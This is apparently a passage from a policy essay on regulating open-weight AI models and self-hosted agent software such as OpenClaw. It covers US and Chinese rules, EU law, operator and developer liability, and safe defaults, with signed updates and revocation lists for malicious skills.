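A country's rules bind only the developers and companies it can reach. If the US stopped its developers from publishing strong models, Americans could download Chinese ones instead. Kitson (2026), in *US AI restrictions could give Chinese competitors an edge*, reports a similar worry about the June restrictions on closed models. Just Security thinks export controls on open models would probably be porous and prefers matching the form of release to each model's risk.

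The strength of this objection depends on which country's developers are ahead. The strongest open models of 2026 have mostly been Chinese, so attackers could already get most of what limits on American developers alone would withhold. The same limits on Chinese developers would withhold much more, at least until developers elsewhere caught up. But an American rule could matter a great deal if an American company were about to publish the first open model able to help amateurs make biological weapons.

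The US could also restrict the use of foreign models. According to Axios, the administration considered letting American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for breaches. It also considered putting the developers on the Entity List, which would require a licence for US access. Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, reports that the administration had not done so by October. Either policy would mainly affect law-abiding companies, because criminals would keep their copies. Those companies include defenders like Hugging Face, which used GLM-5.2 to investigate the attack on its systems.

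A Lawfare commentary disputes the assumption that domestic rules give ground to China because China won't regulate. China's October draft supports that argument, although controlling exports is different from making models safer. MacCarthy proposes that the US and China cooperate on narrow dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. He thinks the US would have more bargaining power if it required safety reviews for every model sold in its market. An agreement would have to cover the next strong models before they are published.

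### Which rules reach agent software

These model rules mostly don't name agent software. The EU's AI Act covers AI systems as well as models, but largely exempts systems under free and open-source licences unless they fall into regulated categories such as high-risk uses. Its duties for people who use AI systems also don't apply to personal, non-professional use. The Act therefore largely doesn't apply to someone who runs OpenClaw at home to sort mail.

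The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, covers software that companies supply in the EU, whether or not it uses AI. Since September 2026, makers have had to report flaws that attackers are exploiting. From December 2027, they must also ship products with secure default settings and, where applicable, automatic security updates that users can turn off.

The Act exempts open-source software supplied outside commercial activity and places lighter duties on organisations that support open-source projects meant for commercial use. OpenClaw's foundation might be one of these organisations. A company selling a computer with OpenClaw already installed would probably be subject to the full duties, and would have to reconsider OpenClaw's current defaults.

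Other laws apply to the operator, whichever model the agent uses. The June order in the US directed the Attorney General to prioritise cases against people who use AI to break into computers, or who use agents to access data unlawfully in order to commit a crime (Rubin, Gass and colleagues, 2026). Pillsbury lists existing laws that prosecutors could use, including the wire fraud statute.

Such crimes usually require intent, so they usually don't cover accidents. A negligence claim might suit accidents better, but the victim would first have to find the operator, which Shambaugh could not do.

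Courts can also consider the developer's responsibility. Yablonskaya (2026), in *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)*, reports that guidance from China's top court makes providers of software-based generative AI liable only if they were at fault. But according to the official commentary, developers and providers should take more care, relative to users, as systems become more autonomous. With a self-hosted agent, a court might have to divide responsibility among the operator, the developer of the weights and the volunteers who wrote the software.

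### Safe defaults and signed updates

Developers of agent software could make many accidents less likely without waiting for a law. By default, OpenClaw could run in its sandbox, require approval for risky commands and install security updates automatically. The UK AI Security Institute says that safeguards released alongside a model, such as content filters, are trivial to disable but can still prevent accidents and misuse by unsophisticated people.

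Automatic updates could shorten the time users stay vulnerable. In the earlier example, where half of the users still without a fix installed it every 30 days, the average user was vulnerable for about 48 days. Suppose 80% of users kept automatic updates on and half of those still without the fix installed it every 3 days, while the other 20% updated as before. The average would fall to about 17 days, and the 20% who had turned automatic updates off would account for more than half of that.

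Automatic updates need protection because they let the project run new code on every user's machine. The project can sign each update with a secret digital key and build the matching public key into the software, which rejects any update without a valid signature. An attacker who took over the download site could then not pass off malware as an update.

A signature proves where an update came from, but not that the update is safe. If someone stole the signing key, or a government forced the project to use it, harmful code could reach every machine that updates automatically. Requiring several people to approve each release would reduce this risk. Some users choose self-hosting so that nobody else can change their agent, so they need a way to refuse updates, even if refusing leaves them less secure.

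Skills could use a similar system. A registry could sign the skills it has reviewed and publish a list of any it later finds to be malicious. OpenClaw could check the list before running a skill and refuse those on it, which would disable installed copies as well as stop new downloads. This would partially recall malicious skills, which developers can't do with weights, although operators could still delete the check.
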